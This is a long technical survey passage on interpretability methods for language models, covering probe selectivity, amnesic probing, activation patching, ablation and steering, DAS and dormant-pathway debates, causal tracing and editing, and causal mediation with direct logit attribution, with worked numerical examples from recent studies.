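Suppose the test text has 200 words. A linear probe labels 184 of them correctly on the real task (92%) and 130 on the control task (65%), so its selectivity is 27 points. A larger probe labels 188 (94%) and 176 (88%) correctly, for a selectivity of 6 points. The larger probe is more accurate, but it does almost as well on meaningless labels, so its 94% accuracy is weak evidence about the representation. As Barez and colleagues explain, low selectivity means we cannot tell what the probe relied on, though the representation may still encode the property.

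Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for part-of-speech tagging were more selective than multilayer probes of similar accuracy. They also found that in ELMo, an older language model, probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate, but probes on the second layer were substantially more selective. Probe accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to the depth at which a model computes something.

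*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the best strategy is to memorize the training words' labels and guess the most common label for the rest.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a different problem with using random labels to isolate what the probe itself contributes. This works only if nothing in the representation helps predict those labels, and a word's identity helps a great deal. The paper's method, which uses a prompt to get labels from the model itself, scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That small gap made it the least selective method in the comparison, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite.

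One alternative is to measure description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, as in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). Memorizing labels increases the number of bits, so the score penalizes it.

Controls can also test for shortcuts other than word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a written chain of reasoning will recover the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. To control for this, the researchers trained control probes on real labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes at the main layers did better than their controls, by an average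 of 0.284 AUC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

### From extractable to used

A high score from a selective probe shows that a simple operation can extract a property from a layer, but not that any later component performs that operation. The model may have computed the property for another purpose, or copied it along with something else.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, made an early attempt to close this gap, using BERT, a model that predicts missing words. They removed a property such as part of speech from BERT's representations and measured how its predictions changed. To remove the property, they trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated these steps with a new probe on what remained until a probe could do no better than a baseline. If the predictions then changed, the model was probably using the property.

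Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's score for a property was not correlated with how much BERT used that property to predict words. They measured use by deleting the property from BERT's representations and checking how its predictions changed. This method deletes only what a linear probe can find, so the model may still use a nonlinear version of the property. It can also delete other information.

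If the deletion comes after the last layer, any change in the predictions is a direct effect. At earlier layers, the change also includes indirect effects.

### Counting letters

Two studies report that models encode a correct count while giving a wrong answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested base and instruction-tuned versions of six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". On 10,000 prompts with answers balanced between 1, 2 and 3, the base models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered 1, while Llama spread its answers almost evenly regardless of the word.

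The researchers trained a linear probe for each letter and layer. At the last token of the word, average accuracy was above 80% in most layers of every model, and the probes could decode the right count whether or not the model answered correctly. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy fell from above 90% in early layers for counts within a single token, to above 80% at the end of the word, and to below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

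Datta and colleagues did not run a control task. Instead, they used different words for training and testing, and argue that a probe cannot have memorized words it was not trained on. This rules out memorization but not every shortcut. For example, long words tend to contain more of any given letter, so a probe could do better than chance by using length, though length alone seems unlikely to explain 80%.

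To find where the models lose the right answer, Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens to prompts the models got wrong and tracked the probability of the wrong answer minus that of the right one. In Qwen2.5-3B, this difference grew by about 4 percentage points at the second-to-last feed-forward block, 9 at the last layer's attention heads and 8 at its feed-forward block. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last feed-forward block added about 7.5 points, nearly all of the increase. They conclude that these late components suppress the right answer.

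This is weaker evidence than the probe results. Because the researchers chose prompts that led to wrong answers, the gap had to open at some layer. It can also widen while the right answer becomes more likely, as long as the probability of the wrong one rises faster. That could easily happen in late layers, where numerals first become probable.

Removing the late components and checking whether the right count comes out would be a more direct test, but the study doesn't include this ablation. The researchers did use activation patching, copying activations from one prompt into another with a different word or letter. Patching one late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B made the right answer less likely, by 10 to 15% of the difference between the two prompts. They found no head that specialized in carrying the count to the end of the prompt.

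### Counting repeated words

Venkatesh (2026) ran ablations in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*. Venkatesh gave five instruction-tuned models a list of ten "apple"s separated by spaces and asked how many there were. Three got it wrong, and the logit lens showed the wrong answer taking over 85 to 93% of the way through the layers.

| Model | Answer (correct: 10) | Depth at which the wrong answer takes over | Probe R² |
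|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 87.5% (layer 14) | 0.997 at that layer |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 92.8% (layer 26) | 0.95 at that layer |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 85.7% (layer 24) | 0.977 at that layer |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | never | 0.86 at the last layer |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | never | 0.84 at the last layer |

The probes predicted the count from the activation at the end of the prompt. They scored lower at the last layer of the two models that counted correctly than at the takeover layer of the three that failed. Even at the last layer of Llama-3.2-3B, the probe had an R² of 0.93. A probe's score is evidently a poor guide to whether the model will state the count.

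These scores rest on only 13 prompts per model, with lists of 3 to 15 words. Each extra word makes the prompt one token longer, so a probe could get the count from positional information even if the model never counted the words.

The baseline from the input embeddings doesn't rule this out. Its R² was −0.17, which Venkatesh takes as a sign that the count emerges during the model's computation. But every prompt ends in the same token, so the probe received the same embedding each time. He tested each prompt with a probe trained on the other twelve, and with a constant input, such a probe can only predict the average of those twelve counts. That gives an R² of 1 − (13/12)², or −0.17, whatever the later layers do. Adding varying amounts of filler to the instructions would be a better control, because prompt length would no longer reveal the count.

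The ablations are more informative. In Llama-3.2-3B, the lens showed "10" entering layer 26 and "14" coming out of its feed-forward block. Venkatesh replaced the block's output with its average on lists of different words. The model then answered correctly for lists of 8, 9 and 11 words, and was off by one for lists of 10, 12 and 15. Setting the block's output to zero gave the right answer only for 8 words, though it moved the logits towards the right answer at every length.

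In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the feed-forward block of layer 14 did not correct the count. The answer stayed at 8 for lists of 9 to 11 words and changed from 8 to 16 for lists of 12 and 15 words.

The format of the list also affected counting. When Venkatesh separated the words with commas, line breaks or vertical bars, Llama-3.2-3B counted correctly, and the block in layer 26 now favoured the right answer over the wrong one. None of these separators helped Llama-3.2-1B, but it counted ten repeated 1s or 0s correctly.

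### Why a model might not state a count that a probe can find

**The probe may compute the count itself.** A model could store the spelling of "apple" in the word's embedding without counting the p's, and the probe could compute the count from the spelling. This is a serious possibility for single tokens, where Datta and colleagues found high accuracy in the earliest layers. It is less likely to be the whole explanation for words of several tokens, because attention must first bring information about the earlier tokens to the last one. In Venkatesh's study, the probe may be converting position into a count, and the results don't rule this out for any of the five models.

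**The model may encode the count but never use it.** This describes Llama-3.2-1B better than Venkatesh's own account does, in which a late block overwrites a correct count. The lens showed "12" entering layer 14 for every tested list of 8 to 15 words, so the leading number in the output's format did not depend on the list's length even before that layer. "10" was among the top five tokens after that layer, but removing the block did not make the model output it. Datta and colleagues found that accuracy dropped between the word and the end of the prompt, which also suggests that some of the information never reaches the position where it is needed. Neither counting study tested this explanation directly by deleting the directions that the probe uses, as in amnesic probing, and checking whether the answer changes.

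**The model may use the count until a later component overrides it.** The best evidence comes from Llama-3.2-3B, where a roughly correct number appears in the output's format, a later block replaces it, and changing that block's output restores a roughly correct answer. The lens also showed "10" entering the block for lists of 11 and 12 words, so the number is only roughly correct. Venkatesh reports no ablation for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the lens could not have shown "10" in that model because the tokenizer splits it into single digits.

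### When similarity stands in for a probe

Models also fail to correct false claims that they can recognise. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, presented eight models with 300 false premises, first alone and then as part of a routine task. In the task, each model failed to correct between 19% and 90% of the premises it had corrected when they were presented alone. Some of these failures occurred because the task prompts told models to avoid unrequested commentary.

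Chen and colleagues argue that the models still register the error. In Qwen3.5-9B, the activations on the false claim had a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the two versions, and the claim's perplexity was also similar in both (r = 0.96). But the claim was worded the same way in both versions, so one would expect both results even if the model had not registered the error in either. The researchers did not train a probe to distinguish true claims from false ones.

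In a causal test, the researchers took the average difference between activations when the model corrected a claim and when it complied, and added this direction at a middle layer. On 134 claims that Qwen3.5-9B had not corrected, the correction rate rose from 0 to 58.2%. In a separate comparison, the correction rate was 50% with the learned direction and 10% with a random one. This is good evidence that the model can still produce the correction during the task. It doesn't establish that the model had already identified the error before the intervention, since the added direction may have prompted it to check. The intervention also reduced accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 77.6% to 61.0%.

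Activation similarity can also be misleading in late layers, as Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) found in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*. They compared activations for the same word in two contexts, such as "bank" for money and "bank" of a river, in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. In the Qwen model, the median cosine distance between the two activations rose from 0.38 in early layers to 0.63 in middle layers, then fell to 0.42 in late ones, but the next-token predictions, read with the logit lens, kept diverging. When they swapped late-layer activations between contexts, about 95% of the top ten predicted tokens matched those of the activation's original context.

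Activations that grow more similar can therefore still lead to very different predictions. Replacing the whole vector near the end leaves few layers to change the result, so the swap is less impressive than it sounds. Some of the differences may also have little to do with meaning. In one example, "The bank of the river was muddy", the clarifying words come after "bank", so the activation at "bank" cannot reflect them.

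### How much information reaches the logits

A model can also encode a property that changes its scores without changing its answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three vision-language models and asked for a one-word reply on whether a particular object was present. They trained probes to recover details of the image from the residual stream, tuned-lens scores across the layers, and the final logits.

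For Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe on the best layer of the residual stream identified which of eight colours an object was with an accuracy of 0.85. Using the tuned-lens scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer gave 0.62, while using the final logits for the same two words gave 0.14, barely above the 0.12 expected from guessing. Using more of the highest final logits, as many as the model has layers, raised the accuracy to 0.84, nearly matching the residual stream. The researchers could also recover features of the object that the question had not mentioned, though less accurately.

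The tuned-lens scores and final logits retained background details less well. When probes estimated the number of other objects, their average error was 0.60 using the residual stream, 1.13 using the tuned-lens scores and 1.78 using the two final logits, compared with 2.00 for the baseline. Using twice as many final logits as the model has layers reduced the error to 1.27.

The unembedding discards very little information in principle. The vocabulary is so much larger than the residual stream that the full set of logits would usually be enough to reconstruct the normalized vector. The colour can therefore directly affect the logits of dozens of words that the model is very unlikely to produce, while barely affecting the choice between "yes" and "no". A probe on the last layer would find the colour, and someone with access to the logits might too, but a reader of the model's reply would see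 no sign of it. When Fedzechkina and colleagues gave the probe only the top 20 logits for each reply, which is all that some commercial interfaces provide, it still identified the colour with an accuracy of up to 0.48.

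## Changing a representation and measuring what the model says

A lens or a probe can find information in a layer, but neither shows that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change an activation, let the rest of the forward pass run as usual, and compare the output with the original. The most common method is activation patching, which takes the new activation from the same model's run on another prompt.

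### Activation patching step by step

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain the method in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with the example of finding the components that lead a model to output "Paris" as the Eiffel Tower's location.

1. Choose two prompts that differ only in the fact under study, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" (the clean prompt) and "The Colosseum is in" (the corrupted prompt).
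2. Run the model on the clean prompt and store one activation, such as the output of an attention head at the last token.
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt without changing anything, as a baseline.
4. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the activation with the stored one and let all later components recompute.
5. Compare the runs with a metric, usually a logit difference. Here it is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome".

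The two names may take different numbers of tokens, so researchers either patch at a position that both prompts have, such as the last token, or choose names with the same number of tokens.

The usual score is the share of the gap between the two unpatched runs that the patch closes:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. Recovery is then (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75, and "Paris" now has the higher logit even though the prompt is about the Colosseum.

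Recovery scores for different components need not add up to 1, so a score of 0.75 doesn't mean that the head accounts for three quarters of the effect. Another head that carries the same information might also score 0.75. Scores can even fall below 0 or rise above 1. Recovery also depends on the metric. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only possible answers, the same three runs would give "Paris" probabilities of 0.98, 0.12 and 0.92, and recovery measured by probability would be 0.93. A patch can score well above zero without changing the answer. If it raised the logit difference from −2 to −0.5, recovery would be 0.25, but the model would still output "Rome".

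Patching also detects only what differs between the prompts. The correct answer to both prompts here is a place, so a component that represents "the answer is a place" would score about zero, even if the model depends heavily on it.

### Restoring and destroying

The example above puts a clean activation into a corrupted run (denoising). This tests whether the activation is enough to restore the answer, given everything else in the corrupted run. Researchers can also put a corrupted activation into a clean run (noising), which tests whether the clean activation is necessary for the answer.

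Restoring a head and destroying it can give different results. Suppose two heads each copy the landmark's city to the last token, and either copy is enough for the model to answer "Paris". Restoring either head brings back the answer, but destroying only one changes nothing because the other still supplies the city. Now suppose that a later component responds only when both heads are active. Destroying either head then removes the answer, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. A researcher who ran only one of the tests could therefore wrongly conclude that neither head matters.

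### Ablation, steering and swaps

Ablation destroys a representation without needing a paired prompt. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros, which may remove more than intended. If a head adds roughly the same vector on every prompt and later layers depend on it, zeroing the head removes this constant along with the concept. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a set of reference prompts, which keeps the constant and removes what varies. But the model may never produce this average. For example, if a component has one value for singular subjects and another for plural ones, the average matches neither. Resampled ablation uses the component's value on another input. The model does produce this value, but it may conflict with the other activations in the run, and it brings in information about the other input.

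The choice of replacement can change the conclusion, as in Venkatesh's counting study, where mean ablation corrected more answers than zero ablation. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) also mentions optimal ablation, which picks the replacement that distorts the model least.

To ablate one direction instead of a whole component, researchers subtract the part of the activation that lies along it. For a direction v of length 1, this is x − (x·v)v. Steering adds a multiple of the direction instead:

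x_new = x + αv

Steering can show that a direction is able to push the output towards a concept. It is weaker evidence that the model normally uses that direction, because a large enough α can create a signal that would not otherwise be in the model.

A coordinate swap exchanges the amounts of two concepts that are already in the activation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the procedure for J-lens vectors. Take the vectors v₁ for "spider" and v₂ for "ant", and find the amounts a and b for which av₁ + bv₂ comes closest to the activation x. Then exchange the amounts:

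x_new = x + (b − a)v₁ + (a − b)v₂

If a is 3 and b is 0.5, the swap removes 2.5 units of "spider" and adds 2.5 units of "ant". The method fits a and b together because the two vectors are usually not at right angles, so a dot product with the "spider" vector would also count some of the "ant". The swap leaves everything outside the plane of the two vectors unchanged. It does nothing if a and b are equal, so a failed swap may mean only that the first concept was weak in that activation. Anthropic's researchers sometimes double the change for this reason.

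Each intervention can change the answer for reasons unrelated to the concept, and so needs its own control.

| Intervention | Another reason the answer might change | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The prompts differ in something else | Patch from a prompt with the same fact in other words |
| Zero ablation | Later layers depend on a constant | Compare with mean ablation |
| Mean ablation | The reference prompts are unusual | Average over a different set |
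| Resampled ablation | The other input adds its own information | Repeat with many inputs |
| Steering | Any push of that size disrupts the model | Add a random direction of equal size |
| Coordinate swap | The change disrupts the model, or carries the answer with it | Swap unrelated concepts by an equal amount; swap the answers themselves and compare |

The control change should be the same size as the real one because larger changes tend to do more damage. A random direction is a weak control because, in thousands of dimensions, it is nearly at right angles to almost any concept, so most later components will hardly respond to it. The direction of an unrelated concept is a stronger control because the model probably does respond to it. Predicting the new answer in advance also helps. Changing "spider" to "ant" should change the answer from 8 to 6, and a change to some other number suggests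 that the swap merely disrupted the model.

Later layers can complicate these comparisons by writing an injected concept back into the J-space. Anthropic's researchers compared the parts of a concept vector inside and outside the J-space, scaled to the same size. They then injected the outside part again while holding the concept's J-lens coordinates at their original values in every layer. This control tests whether the outside part has an effect of its own or works only through the J-space.

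### Activations that the model would never produce

All of these methods assume that the model could plausibly have produced the changed activation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this assumption fails. For example, if a model's natural activations for some class fill a circle, an intervention could combine the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the top point. Both points are natural, but the result lies about 41% further from the centre than the edge of the circle does. Grant and colleagues also tested three common intervention methods on real models, and in each case the changed activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from each other.

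Some of this divergence is harmless. If an activation moves only in directions that do not affect later components, the output does not change. Divergence is harmful when it activates a pathway that the model never uses on real inputs.

Grant and colleagues built a small network to show this. A positive score means class A, and natural class B inputs always score 0. They steered two class B activations by adding the difference between the two classes' average activations, and both scores became positive. One score came from a unit that natural class A inputs also use, while the other came entirely from a unit that no natural input activates. Both interventions worked if judged by the output alone, but only the first used the network's normal route.

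An intervention can also appear to work in one context and fail in another. When Grant and colleagues added a context signal to the network, the same intervention produced class A at low values of the signal and an unrelated class C at higher values, which would not have produced class C without the intervention. Testing every context is impossible, so they recommend testing several and reporting how far the changed activations are from natural ones.

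They also tried to reduce the divergence while searching for a direction, using a training penalty that pulls each changed activation towards the average of natural activations that have the intended values. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without making the interventions less accurate. They acknowledge that smaller divergence does not guarantee that the intervention avoids hidden pathways.

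### A direction that works through a dormant pathway

Researchers often patch a single direction instead of a whole component, because they expect a concept to be a direction. With v again of length 1, a patch from prompt A into prompt B sets the amount of v to its value on A:

x_new = x_B + (x_A·v − x_B·v)v

Researchers often find the direction v with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts v by gradient descent until patching it has the intended effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues argue that DAS can find directions the model doesn't use.

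Their toy example has one input, x, three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and an output equal to twice the second unit plus the third. The output is therefore always x, and the input reaches it through the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is connected to the output but dormant, since it is always 0. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that combines the first two units equally, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces the same output as an input of 5 while leaving the third unit unchanged, because the variation in the disconnected unit activates the dormant one.

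This can easily happen in feed-forward blocks. In GPT-2 Small, a block expands the vector to 3,072 hidden values and then reduces it to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden values have no effect on the block's output. Makelov and colleagues gave the model unfinished sentences in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands a drink to someone, so the right next word is "Mary". They tried to make the model choose the repeated name, "John", by patching between sentences that listed the names in opposite orders. They then measured how much of the original logit difference each patch removed.

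| What they patched (layer 8, last token) | Logit difference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden values of the feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in those values, found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream, found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

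Patching one direction in the block had a considerable effect even though patching the whole block had almost none, and most of that effect disappeared without the disconnected part. Both results are suspicious, and the residual stream direction showed neither. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the block may really contain two opposing signals that normally cancel, but they think this is unlikely to be true of as many blocks as it would take to explain their results.

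Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that removing the disconnected part of a direction can make even a genuine direction look suspicious. In the toy network, patching the third unit from the run on input 5 into the run on input 1 gives the right output of 5, but patching only the connected part of that direction gives 1.8.

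This calculation leaves the connected part shorter than length 1. Rescaling it makes the patch give 5 again, which weakens Wu and colleagues' objection instead of strengthening it as they expect. But the misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, so in the toy network the check flags both directions without rescaling and neither with it. Makelov and colleagues say the distinction between these directions is artificial, since rotating the hidden units would exchange their roles. The GPT-2 comparison between one direction and the whole block doesn't depend on the toy network.

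Wu and colleagues also object that a direction that changes only 4.2% of answers is a failed search rather than a misleading success. They point out that lowering the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would remove about half of the logit difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended the metric because several components often contribute to one answer, so a component that consistently removes half the difference matters even if it cannot change the answer alone. Both points are reasonable. Reporting both the shift in logits and the share of changed answers lets readers see whether the two measures agree.

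The 2023 and 2024 papers could not determine how often a search finds such pathways, because nobody knew which successful patches were genuine. Liu and Chen made cases with known answers by planting hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt, so the models behave as before, and switching them off shows which interventions relied on them. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", and with the three kinds of pathway that are easiest to detect, 81 to 100% of DAS's successes got most of their effect from the planted pathways. On a task of choosing "is" or "are", the share was 0.2 to 76%.

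These results are also evidence against using distance from natural activations as a warning sign. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures did worse than chance at identifying successes that depended on a planted pathway (AUC 0.21 to 0.46), because the activations in those successes tended to be closer to natural ones than the activations in genuine successes.

Checking later layers worked better. Liu and Chen limited each neuron in the later layers to the range of values it takes in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the effect disappeared. This test identified the misleading successes well when the pathway pushed neurons outside their usual range (AUC 0.82 to 1.00). It did much worse on the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unusual (AUC 0.39 to 0.70).

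When Liu and Chen applied the same check to unmodified models, no more than 0.8% of successes from standard methods depended on neurons outside their usual range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B in searches that had to avoid the most likely genuine directions, where the check flagged 49 of 154 successes on the "is" or "are" task in one set of runs. So DAS readily uses a dormant pathway if one exists, but there is little evidence that ordinary patches often do so in unmodified models. The check would probably miss cases in which every neuron stays within its usual range, since it caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases of this kind.

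### Causal tracing and editing facts

Patching has also led to a dispute about where models store facts. In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a restoring test that corrupts a prompt by adding noise instead of swapping in a different landmark. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes how the test adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, such as "The Space Needle", and then restores activations from the clean run at one position. In the paper's example, noise reduces the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The activations that restore this probability are the ones that carry information about the fact.

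On average, restoring feed-forward activations in fairly early layers had the largest effect. Meng and colleagues therefore chose such layers for ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing one matrix in a feed-forward block. ROME works well, which seemed to confirm that the facts were in those layers.

Hase and colleagues tested this link on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing a layer should work best on the facts that tracing locates in that layer. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

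ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, which left little variation in success for tracing to predict. This also weakens the original argument, because if an edit works in nearly every layer, its success in one layer is poor evidence that the fact is stored there. Hase and colleagues also found no useful relationship between tracing results and editing success with other editing methods, models and datasets. Tracing predicted success somewhat better when they made the editing task more like tracing, so that the edit had to restore the right answer from a noisy prompt. Even then, the choice of layer mattered much more.

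Makelov and colleagues offer the explanation that an edit could also work by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the edited feed-forward block stores the fact. They show that patching one direction in such a block is roughly equivalent to the kind of edit that ROME makes. Wu and colleagues object that the supporting experiment trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so the direction may have learned only to return the other fact's answer. Liu and Chen make the explanation more plausible by showing that optimization finds dormant pathways when they are available. But they tested changes to activations, not edits to weights, so their results don't show that ROME works this way.

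Causal tracing and editing also measure different things. Tracing finds activations that carry information during one run, while an edit to the weights succeeds wherever it can override that information before the output. Later layers process whatever they receive, so an edit can work before or after the place where the model normally retrieves a fact.

### One effect, several possible routes

Even a well-controlled patch measures only the total effect, which combines the direct and indirect effects. In the landmark example, the patch raised the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" by 4.5. The head's new output might add all 4.5 directly through the unembedding, with later layers adding nothing overall. It might instead add nothing directly, with the 4.5 coming from a later feed-forward block that uses the output to look up the landmark. Or it might add 6 directly while later layers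 subtract 1.5. The recovery is 0.75 in all three cases.

Trying the same patch at different positions or depths doesn't establish whether the representation affects the output directly or through later layers. At an earlier position such as "Tower", any effect on the next word is indirect by definition, but most studies also patch at the last token, where the effect can be direct or indirect. Replacing the whole residual stream at the last token after the last layer always gives a recovery of 1, because the unembedding receives the clean vector. High recovery just before that point shows that the information has reached the last token, but not which components turned it into an answer.

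## Separating the direct effect from effects through later layers

To find out which route an effect takes, researchers make the same change to a component twice. The first time, they measure the total effect by letting all later components respond. The second time, they measure the direct effect by holding the later components at their original values, so that only the changed component's own term in the logits can change.

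### Total, direct and indirect effects

These terms come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable (the mediator). For example, a drug might act on a disease directly but also cause headaches, and the aspirin patients take for those headaches might also affect the disease. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) brought the method to language models. The treatment was a change to the prompt, such as from "The nurse said that" to "The man said that", and the mediators were neurons (single entries of an internal vector) and attention heads.

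Write Y(p, m) for the output on prompt p when the mediator has the value it takes on prompt m. Then

total effect = Y(man, man) − Y(nurse, nurse)

natural direct effect = Y(man, nurse) − Y(nurse, nurse)

natural indirect effect = Y(nurse, man) − Y(nurse, nurse)

The output Y was the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". In this example, Y was 3.1% / 22.4%, or about 0.14, for the nurse and 31.5% / 2.4%, or about 13.1, for the man. Vig and colleagues divided each change in Y by the original value of Y, about 0.14 here, which gives a total effect of about 93.

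"Direct" here means only that the effect avoids the chosen mediator. It may still pass through hundreds of other components. The natural indirect effect is what activation patching measures. To learn whether a component acts on the output directly, one has to change the component itself and treat everything after it as the mediator, as McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, do. Write c for the component's original output, c′ for its replacement, and M(c) for the values that all later components take in response to c:

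total effect = Y(c, M(c)) − Y(c′, M(c′))

direct effect = Y(c, M(c)) − Y(c′, M(c))

indirect effect = Y(c, M(c)) − Y(c, M(c′))

With this order of subtraction, a positive effect means that the component raises the score. McGrath and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their signs are reversed.

### Two worked cases

Suppose a component adds a = 2 to the logit of the right word, and a later component adds b = 3 − 0.7a, which partly cancels the earlier component's effect. In a second model, the earlier component's output a = 2 lies in a direction that has no effect through the unembedding, but a later component takes it as input and adds b = 1.5a to the logit.

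| Logit of the right word | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 2 + 1.6 = 3.6 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| a removed, b free to respond | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| a removed, b held at its original value | 0 + 1.6 = 1.6 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| a kept, b set to its value without a | 2 + 3 = 5 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| **Direct effect** | 3.6 − 1.6 = 2 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| **Indirect effect** | 3.6 − 5 = −1.4 | 3 − 0 = 3 |
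| **Total effect** | 3.6 − 3 = 0.6 | 3 − 0 = 3 |

An ordinary ablation would make the second component look five times as important as the first, but someone who looked only at direct effects would conclude that the second did nothing.

### When the parts do not add up to the total

In both models, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total because the logit is a sum of one term from the component and others from later components. This holds for logits whenever the final normalization divides by the same number in every run, but effects on probabilities generally don't add up. Suppose there are two possible answers, and a component raises the right answer's logit by 2 relative to the wrong one's, which causes a later component to raise it by another 2. The right answer then has a probability of 0.98. Removing either contribution alone reduces this to 0.88, so the direct and indirect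 effects are each 0.10. Removing both reduces it to 0.50, so the total effect is 0.48.

Vig and colleagues' definitions can fail to add up even without a softmax, because the change to the prompt and the change to the mediator may interact. If the output rises by 1 only when both change, the total effect is 1 but the direct and indirect effects are both 0. If either change is enough to raise it by 1, both effects are 1, and they add up to 2. The sum is right only if changing the mediator has the same effect on both prompts:

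Y(man, man) − Y(man, nurse) = Y(nurse, man) − Y(nurse, nurse)

When Vig and colleagues checked this for attention heads in GPT-2 small, the two sides agreed fairly well, with a slope of 1.04 and an R² of 0.78.

*Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (Ban, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) defines the direct and indirect effects so that they always add up to the total. It measures the indirect effect on the changed prompt, as the left side of the equation does, and takes logarithms of odds so that ratios become differences. When the two effects are added, the term Y(man, nurse) appears once with each sign and cancels. The interaction remains, but it is counted as part of the indirect effect, so when the output needs both changes, the direct effect is 0 and the indirect effect is 1.

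Adding up the effects of many components is a separate problem. In GPT-2 small, Vig and colleagues changed neurons one at a time and got indirect effects that added up to 4.0, while changing all the neurons together gave 112.3. They conclude that neurons reinforce one another. But their measure is a ratio, and independent effects on a ratio multiply. Ten neurons that each independently multiplied the odds of "he" by 1.6 would score 0.6 each and 6 in total, yet together they would multiply the odds by 110 and score 109. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the neurons interact. For attention heads, the separate effects added up to within about 11% of the joint effect. But those effects came from a different dataset and were much smaller (a total effect of 0.25 in GPT-2 small), and adding and multiplying give nearly the same result for small changes.

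### Direct logit attribution

Researchers can compute direct effects from a single run, without changing anything:

1. Run the model and store the component's output c at the last position, along with σ, the number by which the final normalization divides the stream.
2. Divide c by σ and multiply by G, the fixed weights that the normalization applies to each entry.
3. Multiply the result by the token's column of the unembedding, or by the difference between two columns for a logit difference.

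In symbols, with Uᵢ for the column of token i:

direct effect on token i = (c/σ)·G·Uᵢ

McGrath and colleagues also subtract the average logit over the vocabulary, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. They show that the result exactly equals the direct effect of setting the component's output to zero, as long as σ stays fixed. If the ablation instead uses an output c′ from another prompt, c − c′ replaces c. This usually changes the result only slightly, because the component's output on an unrelated prompt adds little to the same word's logit.

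Direct logit attribution takes little compute, covers every component at once, and works equally well for one concept direction within an activation. But it leaves out the later component's response, so it gives zero for the component in the second worked case and can overstate the influence of the component in the first.

### Path patching

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to trace the indirect routes. It lets a change travel from one component to a chosen receiver and blocks other routes. To measure how attention head A affects the output through a later head B:

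1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a changed prompt, and store the outputs of all heads.
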